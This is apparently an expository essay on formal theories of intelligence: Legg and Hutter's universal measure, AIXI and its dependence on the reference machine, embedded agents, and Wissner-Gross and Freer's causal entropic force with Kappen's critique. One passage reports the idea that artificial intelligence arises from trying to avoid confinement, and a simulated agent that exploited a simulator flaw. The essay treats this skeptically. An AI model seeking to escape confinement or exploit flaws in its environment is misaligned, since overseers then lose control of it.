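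The totals also show how much the first few cycles can matter. An agent that climbs once by luck and never again earns 0.266, while one that rests for two cycles, works out how the slide gives rewards and then plays perfectly earns only 0.130. Hibbard (2008) objects more generally, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, that lucky choices in the early cycles of simple environments may count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. He suggests giving agents more time in more complex environments. The Legg-Hutter sum does include slides whose rewards shrink more slowly, so that agents benefit from learning, but their rules contain an extra number, which usually requires a longer program and so gives them less weight.

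Legg and Hutter are unsure where people belong in the ranking. A person should do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They say that some learning algorithms might match or exceed a person's universal intelligence, but that only experiments could tell.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. Suppose that it has reached a history $h$ of actions, observations and rewards. It gives each environment $\nu$ a weight

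$$w(\nu \mid h) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(h)}{\sum_{\rho} 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(h)},$$

where $\nu(h)$ is the probability that $\nu$ would have produced those observations and rewards in response to those actions. It then follows the policy

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h),$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the reward it can still expect from $\nu$ if it follows $\pi$ from now on.

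The weights used for prediction are the posterior probabilities of the environments, obtained by the same method as in Solomonoff's predictor. The maximisation then chooses actions by comparing whole policies, including how each action affects what the agent will learn and be able to do later. If actions did not affect the data, only prediction would be needed. Legg and Hutter therefore pair Solomonoff induction with passive environments and AIXI with active ones.

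The slide example illustrates both parts. Suppose only two environments are possible, one with a working slide and one with a broken slide that gives no reward. If the program for the working slide is two bits shorter, its weight is four times as large, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that climbs first, and continues only if the slide gives a reward, has an expected reward of $0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{64}$, or about 0.27. Resting forever gives only 0.063, so AIXI climbs.

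If the program for the broken slide is instead three bits shorter, the working slide has a probability of one ninth. Climbing is then worth 0.051, less than resting, so AIXI rests, which is the right choice given its beliefs. Both environments give the same reward for resting, so those beliefs do not change and AIXI never climbs, even if the slide works. A predictor in the same position would lose nothing, because it would forecast every reward it received.

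AIXI maximises Υ because of how the two are defined. Before the first cycle, there is no history and the weights in AIXI's sum are proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so AIXI maximises Υ itself, apart from a constant factor. Legg and Hutter say they derived the measure from an ordering of agents in Hutter's earlier work, which he had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter give more weight to theorems on what AIXI can do, such as the result that it converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so.

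Neither Υ nor AIXI can be computed, because both depend on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is uncomputable. Even if K were supplied, calculating AIXI's expectations over all possible futures would be infeasible. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although nobody can check a sequence for every regularity. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by sampling environment programs and scoring an agent on the sample.

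Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable policies can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score, which is the maximum, on a version of Υ with discounted rewards. Such a policy can store AIXI's actions for the first $k$ cycles in a table and do anything afterwards. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before and the agent can receive four different percepts (combinations of observation and reward), a table of 349,525 actions covers ten cycles and comes within 0.001 of AIXI's score. The table exists, but nobody has a way to calculate its entries.

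If an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, Legg and Hutter count it as intelligent, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous lookup table. Many people would not call a lookup table intelligent, and the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary table of answers to argue that a machine could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter also leave efficiency out of their definition, since nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

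### How much depends on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine is a limited problem for a predictor, because changing the machine only adds a constant to the bound on the predictor's errors. Leike and Hutter show that the problem is not limited in this way for AIXI.

Hibbard had already proved a simpler result about the measure. For any chosen environment, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-digit program "1" and accepts ordinary programs only if they begin with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and eleven zeros are enough to reduce the combined weight of all the others to less than 0.001. An agent's score is therefore almost exactly half its reward in the chosen environment. If that environment is chess, Deep Blue scores higher than every learner that plays worse chess.

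Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of machine can ruin AIXI's behaviour. Their main construction, which they call the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing, and an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$, which is the weighted average of all environments. They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent obeys $\pi$. After the first disobedient action, it pays a reward of 0 for ever. The new mixture is

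$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Every computable environment keeps some weight in $\xi'$, so it still counts as a universal mixture, and some universal machine corresponds to it.

An agent that obeys $\pi$ never receives evidence against $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ assign the same probabilities to everything it sees. Its belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is about 99% when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Disobeying earns zero reward if $\nu$ is the true environment and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps obeying if it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so. The broken slide deterred the agent in the same way, but here the threatened loss of reward applies to every deviation from $\pi$, in every environment.

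An agent with a dogmatic prior can do worse than chance. Leike and Hutter consider a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns a third of the maximum reward, while a random guesser earns half. The agent's predictions of its own rewards still converge to the truth, but it learns only about the part of the environment it visits, so it never discovers that it could earn more elsewhere. The effect disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the threat of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its choices.

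An AIXI built on one machine can have a Υ score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine supplies the weights. The weights can also be chosen so that a given AIXI scores almost 0 while agents that start with a different action score almost 1. To do this, nearly all the weight is put on an environment that never gives any reward if the agent's first action is the one that AIXI would take, and gives the maximum reward forever otherwise. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives that policy a score very close to the highest possible.

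Legg and Hutter knew in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for instance by capping its number of states and symbols. They expected the choice among simple machines to have only a minor effect on the scores of highly intelligent agents. They also reported that the ranking of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

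This reply has some force, because Leike and Hutter prove that bad machines exist, not that a machine chosen without an ulterior purpose would be bad. They also call their own machines unnatural. But limiting complexity may not exclude every biased machine. By their estimate, a dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ can run the original machine's programs with about seven extra bits. Describing the dogmatic machine on the original one takes roughly as many bits as describing the original machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant that Leike and Hutter do not calculate. If the policy is to do nothing, its description is very short. The smallest universal machines may be too small to be built this way, but nobody has shown that they are free of accidental biases.

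Attempts to single out a natural machine have not succeeded. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring short translation programs to and from some agreed machine only moves the problem to the choice of that machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives what it calls a partial answer, which narrows the search but does not name a machine. If a class of machines has properties desirable for induction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures.

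Leike and Hutter also show that Pareto optimality does not let us compare agents without weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Every policy, including AIXI, meets this condition, because for any rival there is some environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival. No ranking of agents can therefore hold on all machines.

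They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the chosen machine. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs. An agent called BayesExp does this, and in the long run its average performance approaches the optimum in every computable environment, whatever the machine. However, it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this long-run criterion by falling into a trap where rewards stay low whatever it does, because its performance there is optimal.

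Hutter and Legg still hold to the ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretically well-understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. That description fits the mathematics of AIXI on a given universal Turing machine, but the choice of machine is still open.

### Are simpler worlds more likely?

Even with an agreed reference machine, giving simple environments more weight is open to question. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome measuring intelligence by performance in many environments but reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They have found no solid basis for thinking that a simple account of the world is more probable than a complicated one. They point out that the arguments for simplicity in machine learning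 concern how much computation is needed and how well predictions carry over to new data, and do not require the true hypothesis to be simple.

They also object that people interpret "simplicity" in very different ways, and that science finds simple and complex things side by side, such as elementary particles and the galaxies they form, or cells and mammals. Neither objection weakens Υ much. Kolmogorov complexity is precise once the machine is fixed, although choosing the machine reintroduces some vagueness. Galaxies don't count against short programs either, because a short rule can generate an intricate world. The missing foundation is a more serious problem, since Legg and Hutter do present the weights as prior probabilities.

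Hibbard observes that if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows without limit. Some preference for simplicity is therefore unavoidable in the limit, whatever anyone believes about the world. But this does not explain why each additional bit of complexity should halve the weight, and it allows any particular complex environment to have a large weight.

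Hibbard wants harder environments to count for more. Shorter programs are better when an agent is looking for one that explains its observations, but the programs in Υ are the environments that test the agent, and longer programs tend to be harder tests. To give harder environments more weight, he restricts the measure to a finite number of environments, with a minimum and a maximum size.

Equal weights also fail in Hibbard's finite setting. He considers environments with a fixed number of states that never return to a state they have left, and gives each the same weight. Every agent then gets the same score. For each environment that gives a high reward for an action, another is identical up to that moment but gives a low reward. Past experience therefore doesn't help an agent predict future rewards, and learning is useless. Critics have used a similar theorem, "No Free Lunch", to argue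 that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem requires equal weights, which they do not use. Hibbard's result supports this answer, but it also means that a score for learning always depends on some assumption about which worlds are common. He proposes environments written in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because our world is largely predictable in numerical terms.

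Dominitz and Manski see Υ as one application of Bayesian decision theory, which averages over possible states of the world using subjective probabilities. They also describe two criteria that don't need probabilities, *maximin* and *minimax regret*. Maximin ranks an action by its worst outcome, and minimax regret ranks it by the most it can fall short of the best action for the true state. Decision theory does not rank any of the three criteria as more intelligent than the others.

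However, both alternatives give every agent the same score when applied to all computable environments. One computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, so every agent's worst outcome is 0. Others each give the full reward for one particular long sequence of actions and nothing for any other. For any agent, we can choose a sequence it is very unlikely to produce, so its greatest regret is 1, or as close to 1 as we like.

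These criteria can distinguish between agents only after somebody has narrowed the set of possible environments. Dominitz and Manski would agree, since they think intelligence is largely the ability to specify a realistic set of possibilities, neither too narrow nor too wide, though they admit that "realistic" is vague. Their approach replaces the choice of a reference machine with a judgement about which environments to take seriously. Econometricians know how to argue about such judgements in a particular study, for example when some people don't answer a survey, but Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that applies before anybody has chosen a problem.

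### Agents that are part of their world

Υ also assumes that an agent is separate from its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because AIXI's model of the world places AIXI outside it. Nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and an accident or another agent could change its program. The paper studies a variant called joint AIXI, which applies a universal distribution to actions and percepts together. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this direct approach would fail. The paper reports both positive and negative results.

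*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, extends AIXI to worlds that contain other learning agents. While AIXI has beliefs about environments, the new agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it has to predict its own actions as well as what it will observe. It starts by giving simpler universes more weight, as AIXI does with environments.

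The difference matters when agents resemble one another. Suppose two copies of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent will defect if it treats its own choice as independent of its opponent's. An agent that predicts its own actions can reason that its copy will probably make the same choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues do not need a separate assumption that the agents are similar, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents and therefore already gets more weight.

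The theory has to avoid a regress in which each agent predicts an opponent that is predicting it. An agent's predictions are sure to converge to the truth only if its hypotheses include the true universe, but a universe that contains such agents may be more complex than any hypothesis they can consider. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets agents answer questions about one another's behaviour consistently. Like AIXI, the result is an ideal that no one could run as a program.

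The formula for Υ holds each environment fixed and replaces one agent with another. This makes sense for a game of chess against a fixed opponent. But if the environment contains a copy of the agent, or a rival that can read its program, replacing the agent also changes the environment. An embedded version of Υ would therefore have to sum over universes instead of environments, with a rule for deciding which rewards belong to the agent being tested.

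## Intelligence as keeping future options open: Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropy

Calculating Υ requires a rule in each environment for what earns a reward, but Wissner-Gross and Freer use no rewards. They extend the entropic forces of thermodynamics from a system's present arrangement to its possible futures.

### An ordinary entropic force

Physicists distinguish a system's *macrostate*, such as the position of a piston, from its *microstates*, the detailed arrangements of molecules that fit that position. The more microstates a macrostate $X$ has, the higher its entropy $S(X)$. At temperature $T$, the entropic force on a system in macrostate $X_0$ is

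$$F(X_0) = T\,\nabla_X S(X)\big|_{X_0},$$

where the gradient $\nabla_X S$ gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

In an article reproduced in the blog post *Thursday Words* (2021), the science writer Don Monroe describes a piston between a gas-filled compartment and a nearly empty one. As the piston moves toward the empty side, the gas in the full compartment gains more entropy than the gas in the other loses. For an ideal gas, $n$ molecules in a compartment of length $x$ have an entropy of $n k_B \ln x$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, plus terms that don't depend on $x$. At temperature $T$, each gas therefore pushes on the piston with a force of $n k_B T / x$, which is the force of ordinary gas pressure. With 900 molecules on one side and 100 on the other, the piston comes to rest when the first compartment is nine times as long as the second.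 The molecules move at random, and the piston settles there without being attracted to that position, because far more of their arrangements have it there than anywhere else.

### From arrangements to paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer make two changes. Their microstates are whole paths $x(t)$ that the system could take between now and the horizon τ. Two paths belong to the same macrostate if they start from the same state, so the present state $x(0)$ labels each macrostate. The *causal path entropy* is then

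$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int_{x(t)} \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\ln \Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

This is the usual entropy formula with paths as the outcomes. $\Pr(x(t)\mid x(0))$ is the probability that the system follows a particular path from its present state, averaged over everything its environment might do. The integral covers all possible paths.

A corridor of five cells illustrates the definition. At each step, a particle moves left, stays or moves right with equal probability, but in an end cell it can only stay or move inward, each with probability 1/2. A particle that starts in the middle cell has nine equally likely two-step paths, with an entropy of 3.17 bits. One that starts in an end cell has five paths, two with probability 1/4 and three with probability 1/6, with an entropy of 2.29 bits.

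| Horizon | End cell | Next cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 steps | 2.29 | 2.97 | 3.17 |
| 3 steps | 3.63 | 4.40 | 4.62 |

With a horizon of one step, the middle cell is no better than its neighbours, because the particle cannot reach a wall and lose a choice that soon, but with a horizon of two steps the middle cell is better.

The *causal entropic force* pushes the system toward states with higher path entropy:

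$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}.$$

The causal path temperature $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. Doubling it doubles the force without changing its direction. The horizon τ can change both the strength and the direction, because it determines which paths count toward the entropy.

Physicists had already defined entropies over paths, but those definitions allowed macrostates such as an average over the whole path. The gradient of such an entropy can generally describe only a system's large-scale behaviour. Wissner-Gross and Freer label macrostates by the system's present state, so they can treat the gradient of their entropy as a force currently acting on the system's parts.

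The force vanishes in three cases. If the dynamics are the same everywhere, as in a corridor without ends, all states have equally diverse futures, so the entropy has no gradient. As τ shrinks to zero, the paths have no time to diverge. If the system and its environment are both deterministic, each state has exactly one future, so the entropy is zero everywhere. A critical reply, *Comment* (2013), argues that the force also vanishes in discrete time whenever the noise is the same in every state.

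### Weighing a push by the futures it opens

For their simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer needed a version of the force that a computer could estimate. They took a mechanical system in a bounded region and chose some of its parts to receive the force. At short, regular intervals, a heat reservoir at temperature $T_r$ damps the momentum of those parts and gives them a new random push. Between pushes, the system follows deterministic mechanics.

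A path's probability is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps. A small shift in the starting position changes only the first factor, because each later step depends on the point before it. The random pushes follow a normal distribution, and differentiating the first factor produces a term proportional to the first push, $f_j(0)$. For each forced coordinate $j$, the result is

$$F_j(X_0,\tau) = -\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int_{x(t)} f_j(0)\,\Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\ln\Pr\big(x(t)\mid x(0)\big)\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

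The force is an average of the pushes the system might receive next, weighted by the diversity of the long-term paths each push makes reachable. Suppose the next push is equally likely to go left or right, with two equally likely continuations on the left and eight on the right. Each left-hand path has a probability of 1/4 and each right-hand path 1/16. The left-hand paths contribute 1 bit to the total entropy and the right-hand paths 2 bits, so the net force is to the right.

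The formula counts the diversity of possible futures in every part of the system, including parts the force does not act on directly. The force on one object can therefore depend on the possible futures of another.

A realistic system has too many possible paths to add up, so a program samples them. It simulates many random paths from the present state, records the first push in each and estimates each path's probability. It then averages the pushes, giving more weight to those that led to improbable paths, because when many paths are possible, each has a small probability.

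Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that a physical agent could do the same internally, by sampling futures from a learned model of its world. *Entropically Driven Agents* describes such agents as building a map from estimates of path entropy at their current location, then following the map's gradient.

Prediction is therefore an input to the theory. If an agent's model of the corridor left out the walls, all cells would appear to have the same futures, and the agent would calculate a force of zero even while standing against a wall. Inside Science reports that, under this proposal, a system must predict future histories very quickly to behave intelligently. The researchers gave their simulation software, Entropica, a model of each situation, so the results show what the force does when good predictions are available, but not how an agent would learn to make them. Hutter's work on induction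 addresses how an agent could learn to predict.

### Four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer chose their first two systems as illustrations. The other two represent tool use and social cooperation, abilities associated with the "cognitive niche". According to cognitive niche theory, humans evolved an unusual combination of mental traits because those traits let them adapt faster than they could through natural evolution.

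The first system was a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed it to the centre, which is as far as possible from the walls and so leaves the most varied paths open. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare this with plain diffusion from the same starting point, where the particle's average position would also drift toward the centre but its most likely position would stay where it began.

The second was a pole hanging from a cart that could move from side to side. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole upright and kept it there. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little further energy, whereas a hanging one must first be lifted. They add that whirling the pole, which would also take it through every angle, would restrict its future angular momentum because it would keep turning in one direction. They offer both explanations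 as heuristics, without reporting the path entropy of each position. The small movements of the balanced pole reminded them of the way people sway when standing still.

For the tool-use puzzle, Wissner-Gross and Freer adapted experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal, and only this disc received the force. A small disc outside a tube was the potential tool. Another small disc, the object of interest, was fixed inside the tube, which was too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc struck the tool, which went into the tube and knocked the object loose. The large disc could then push the object around, which they call "a sort of 'play'". Freeing the object added its possible movements to the paths that counted toward causal entropy.

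The cooperation puzzle resembles tests in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants must pull both ends of a rope to bring food within reach. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's version, two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a light handle. A string joined the handles and ran around a movable bar, which carried a third disc that neither could reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer set the masses and drag so that pulling at the same time moved the bar much more strongly than pulling alone or at different times. They also started the discs at unequal positions, so that one could pull the string away from the other if they did not coordinate.

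Each disc received its own causal entropic force. The discs first lined up and then pushed down on the handles together, which brought the third disc within reach of both. Neither was rewarded for helping the other. Each gained future paths when the third disc arrived, and the apparatus was designed so that pushing at the same time was the effective way to get it.

In all four systems, interesting behaviour appeared when the characteristic energy of the forcing, $k_B T_c$, exceeded that of the system's own dynamics, and τ exceeded the characteristic time of those dynamics. For the cart and pole, these are the energy needed to lift the pole and the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity. With a shorter horizon, the sampled futures would end before the benefit of swinging the pole up appeared.

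The energy condition also shows how far $T_c$ is from an ordinary temperature. Lifting a 100-gram pole one metre long from hanging to upright takes about one joule, and $k_B T_c$ equals one joule only when $T_c$ is about $7 \times 10^{22}$ kelvin. In practice, $T_c$ sets the strength of the force, and something other than heat has to supply the energy. Monroe notes that no known fundamental law requires such a force, unlike the ordinary increase in entropy. The science writer Philip Ball points out that Wissner-Gross and Freer simply imposed it on their discs. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that natural selection might favour organisms that behave as if the force acted on them, since keeping options open would help them adapt to change.

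### From a model of adaptive behaviour to an equation for intelligence

Wissner-Gross and Freer described their model as "simple, but general" in an earlier conference abstract, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*. In the journal article they are more careful, calling the model "potentially general" and writing that adaptive behaviour "might emerge" when physical agents maximise the diversity of their future paths. They present the two puzzles as the first standard animal cognition tests to be completed by a simple physical process alone. They also suggest uses well outside the study of behaviour, including a definition of wealth based on causal entropy.

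Wissner-Gross drops most of the qualifications in his public talk *An equation for intelligence*, which TED published as *A new equation for intelligence* (2013). He says he believes there is a single equation for intelligence, and he calls $F = T\,\nabla S_\tau$ the closest thing to an "E=mc²" for intelligence that he has seen. He takes the equation to mean that intelligence is itself a force that maximises future freedom of action.

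The talk also includes a video in which Entropica plays Pong against itself, keeps a social network connected as friends lose touch, sends a fleet of ships through the Panama Canal, and makes money trading a simulated stock. The journal article describes none of these demonstrations. The simulated stock moved within a fixed range, which makes buying low and selling high far easier than in a real market.

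In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggests that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control as many futures as possible. This reverses the usual story, in which a machine becomes intelligent and then tries to take over the world. He adds that one could redefine artificial general intelligence as the result of a process that tries to avoid confinement. As an early example, he describes a simulated agent on a pogo stick that found a pattern of movements which "broke" the simulation.

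The equation supports the narrower conclusion that a system under this force will tend to move away from constraints, because constraints remove paths. Showing that intelligence consists of such a force would require evidence that intelligent systems in general follow it. The four simulations cannot provide that evidence, because researchers built the simulated systems to follow the force. The pogo-stick result may also come from a mistake in the simulator, since optimisation programs often exploit such mistakes.

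Outside scientists found the work interesting but did not endorse the larger claim. The physicist Max Tegmark told Monroe it was an "intriguing new insight into the physics of intelligence". The computer scientist Jeff Clune told Inside Science that he wanted to better understand how the researchers had achieved their results. He also expressed some reservations, which he thought might come from differences in jargon.

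### Behaviour without a specified reward

The best argument for the proposal is that nobody has to specify what the system should achieve. An engineer who trains a program to balance a pole would normally reward it for keeping the pole upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer's program, Entropica, balanced the pole without such a reward, and the same formula, applied to discs and a tube, produced tool use. This matters most when designers cannot foresee an agent's tasks. They may be unable to write a reward for every situation a robot will meet, but they can expect that keeping its balance and its tools will help in most of them. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, Wissner-Gross similarly writes that a robot holding a tool can reach more futures than one without it.

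An agent that tries to keep its options open still has to pursue particular goals, even if this sometimes reduces its immediate freedom. Wissner-Gross argues that it would do so because some goals are bottlenecks, which limit its options at first but can give it more later. Someone walking through a tunnel has few options until they reach the other end, and someone who invests money has less to spend now but may have more later. Similarly, a player might try to win at chess because winning brings benefits outside the game.

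This explains much sensible behaviour, but only if the horizon and the model are large enough. The agent will enter the tunnel only if τ extends beyond the far end. Checkmate ends a chess game and leaves no further moves, so winning can increase the number of paths only if the model includes what a win brings, such as prize money. The argument also covers only goals that lead to more options later. It gives no reason to prefer one of two goals that open equally diverse futures, even if a person would care very much which one the agent chose.

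The Go programs that helped inspire the paper are an imperfect example of its idea, because they do more than keep game states accessible. Wissner-Gross told io9 that the best programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins. Counting wins requires a rule for who has won, and this rule acts as a reward. A program that only kept as many continuations open as possible would have no basis for choosing winning moves over losing ones.

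The designer still has to make choices when there is no reward. Once the dynamics are fixed, the force depends only on $T_c$ and τ, but the designer must decide which parts of the system receive the force and which objects the model includes. If the model of the tool-use puzzle had left out the disc in the tube, freeing it would have added nothing to the path entropy, and the force would not have driven the large disc to knock it loose. These choices can be much simpler than specifying a reward for every task, which is an advantage, but they still influence what the system does.

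### From scoring states to scoring agents

Causal path entropy is defined for states, so a natural way to rank agents is to start them all in the same state and, for each agent, average the path entropy of the states it visits.

In the corridor, with a horizon of two steps, an agent that walks to the middle and stays there averages 3.17 bits in the long run. One that moves at random averages 2.81, and one that stays in an end cell averages 2.29. This order seems right, but it depends on which futures the calculation counts. If it counted the futures each agent would actually produce, the agent that walks to the middle would score zero, because it always does the same thing, and the random mover would rank first.

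Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulated form avoids this problem. It uses the paths the system would take under random pushes and its own internal forces, without the causal entropic force. The entropy of a state therefore measures how varied the future would be if the agent stopped controlling the system, even though the agent remains in control. Empowerment, a related measure, instead measures how much information an agent's own actions can carry about later states.

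Comparing agents across environments requires further choices. A system with many moving parts can have far more path entropy than a single pole, so the largest system would dominate a sum of the raw values. One could rescale each result so that random behaviour scores 0 and the best achievable average scores 1. In the corridor, the agent that stays at the end would then score about −1.4. One would also have to fix τ, choose the environments and decide how to weight them. The weights in Υ would be one option, but they would bring back the dependence on a reference machine.

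The article does none of this, although Wissner-Gross and Freer envisage measures of adaptiveness for systems ranging from arrangements of biological molecules to planetary ecosystems. It does describe agents by their strength, $T_c$, and their ability to anticipate the future, τ, but neither would work as a score by itself. A larger $T_c$ makes an agent push harder in the same direction, even if that direction is a mistake. A longer τ helps only if the agent can predict that far ahead, and the formula assumes the path probabilities are already correct.

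In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, Wissner-Gross argues that intelligence is a process of maximising freedom, which can exist only over an extended period, and that scientists should stop treating it as a static property. This fits with scoring an agent over a whole run instead of at one moment. Two agents that both try to keep their options open may still differ greatly in how well they do it. Much of that difference would come from the accuracy of their models and the number of futures they can sample before they have to act.

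## Whether causal entropy produces the behaviour claimed for it

Wissner-Gross and Freer attribute the balanced pole and the solved puzzles to the gradient of causal path entropy. Hilbert Kappen, a neurophysics researcher at Radboud University Nijmegen, disputes this in *Comment*. Using their definition, he argues that the entropy has no gradient in their examples and so cannot explain the behaviour they report.

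### Why the force comes out as zero

Kappen divides time into steps. At each step, the laws of motion carry the system from its present state to a definite next state, and a random push then moves it off that state:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + f(x_t) + \xi_t .$$

Here $f$ stands for the laws of motion and $\xi_t$ for the push, which follows a normal distribution with variance $\nu$.

What happens next depends only on the present state, so the uncertainty about a whole path is a sum. It consists of the uncertainty about the first step, plus the average uncertainty about the second, and so on up to the horizon:

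$$S(x_0) = s(x_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\big[s(x_t)\mid x_0\big],$$

where $s(x)$ is the entropy of a single step from state $x$ and $T$ is the number of steps.

The next state follows a bell curve centred on $x + f(x)$. The entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width. In one dimension, with variance $\nu$, it is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\nu)$ bits, or 2.05 bits when $\nu = 1$. The laws of motion can shift the centre of the curve anywhere, but they don't change its width.

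If the noise is the same in every state, each step adds the same amount of entropy wherever the system is. A ten-step path has 20.5 bits of entropy whether a particle starts beside a wall or in the middle of its box. Because the entropy is the same everywhere, it has no slope and the force is zero, however short the steps are.

The simulations appear to meet this condition. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's equations, the heat reservoir has a single temperature and its pushes have the same typical size in every state.

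A shorter argument gives the same result. Between pushes the motion is deterministic, so the sequence of pushes determines the path, and different sequences lead to different paths. The entropy of the paths therefore equals the entropy of the pushes, which does not depend on the starting point. The same reasoning applies to the puzzle in which a large disc frees a small one from a tube. The freed disc moves only when something strikes it, so the pushes on the large disc determine its path, and it adds no further uncertainty.

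When the noise varies from place to place, Kappen's formula allows a force, but the force points toward stronger noise, because quadrupling the variance adds one bit to the entropy of each step. Following that force would expose a system to more random disturbance, which doesn't obviously keep its options open.

### What happens at the walls

Kappen allows an exception for absorbing walls, which remove any path that touches them. For example, a walker in a row of five cells takes two steps, each to the left or right with equal probability. The entropy of its path depends on what happens when it tries to step off the end.

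| Rule at the ends of the row | End cell | Next cell | Middle cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walker can only move inward | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| A blocked move leaves the walker where it is | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Paths that leave the row are deleted | 1 bit | 1.5 bits | 2 bits |
| Paths that leave are deleted and the rest rescaled | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 2 bits |

Under the first rule, a walker in an end cell has no choice at its first step and two options at its second, which makes 1 bit. From the next cell, the first step adds 1 bit, but half the time it leads to the end cell, where the second step adds nothing, so the total is 1.5 bits. Only the middle cell guarantees two options at both steps, which makes 2 bits, so a causal entropic force would push the walker there.

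Under the second rule, there are four equally likely paths from every cell. In the end cell, one of these is to bump into the wall twice. The entropy is 2 bits everywhere, so the force disappears, even though the walker still cannot pass the walls.

Deleting the paths that leave restores the force. The end cell loses two of its four paths, and the next cell loses one. Each surviving path has probability one quarter and contributes half a bit of entropy. Rescaling the surviving probabilities to sum to 1 changes the entropy only for the cell next to the end.

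The second rule corresponds to elastic walls, which a particle bounces off. Kappen treats a path that bounces as the mirror image of one that would have continued beyond the wall, so the bounce does not change the entropy. This depends on counting momentum as part of the state, because momentum distinguishes a particle that has bounced from one that arrived at the same place directly.

The article is hard to place in the table. In the derivation, Wissner-Gross and Freer state that paths running outside the allowed region have probability zero, which could mean that their program deleted such paths. But Kappen reports that they explicitly describe the collisions in all their examples as elastic. Elastic walls keep every path inside the region, so the statement is true without any paths being deleted, and the force is zero. The derivation doesn't settle which treatment they used, because they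 take the next position to be normally distributed, which gives some probability to every position, including those beyond the wall.

If the program did delete paths, the particle in the box would move to the centre as reported, because the calculation would count touching a wall as the end of a future. Kappen concludes that the walls alone would then be responsible for the behaviour. It is less clear how deleting paths could explain the pole result, since walls at the ends of a track would keep the cart away from them but would not obviously make it swing the pole upright.

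### Hidden variables and continuous time

The proof also requires that the calculation include everything that influences the next step. If some variables are hidden, the visible ones don't fully determine the odds of what comes next, and the entropy of a path is no longer a simple sum over steps. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the behaviour in the tool-use and cooperation puzzles, but not that of the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer never mention that any variables have to be hidden, and their formula includes every part of the system.

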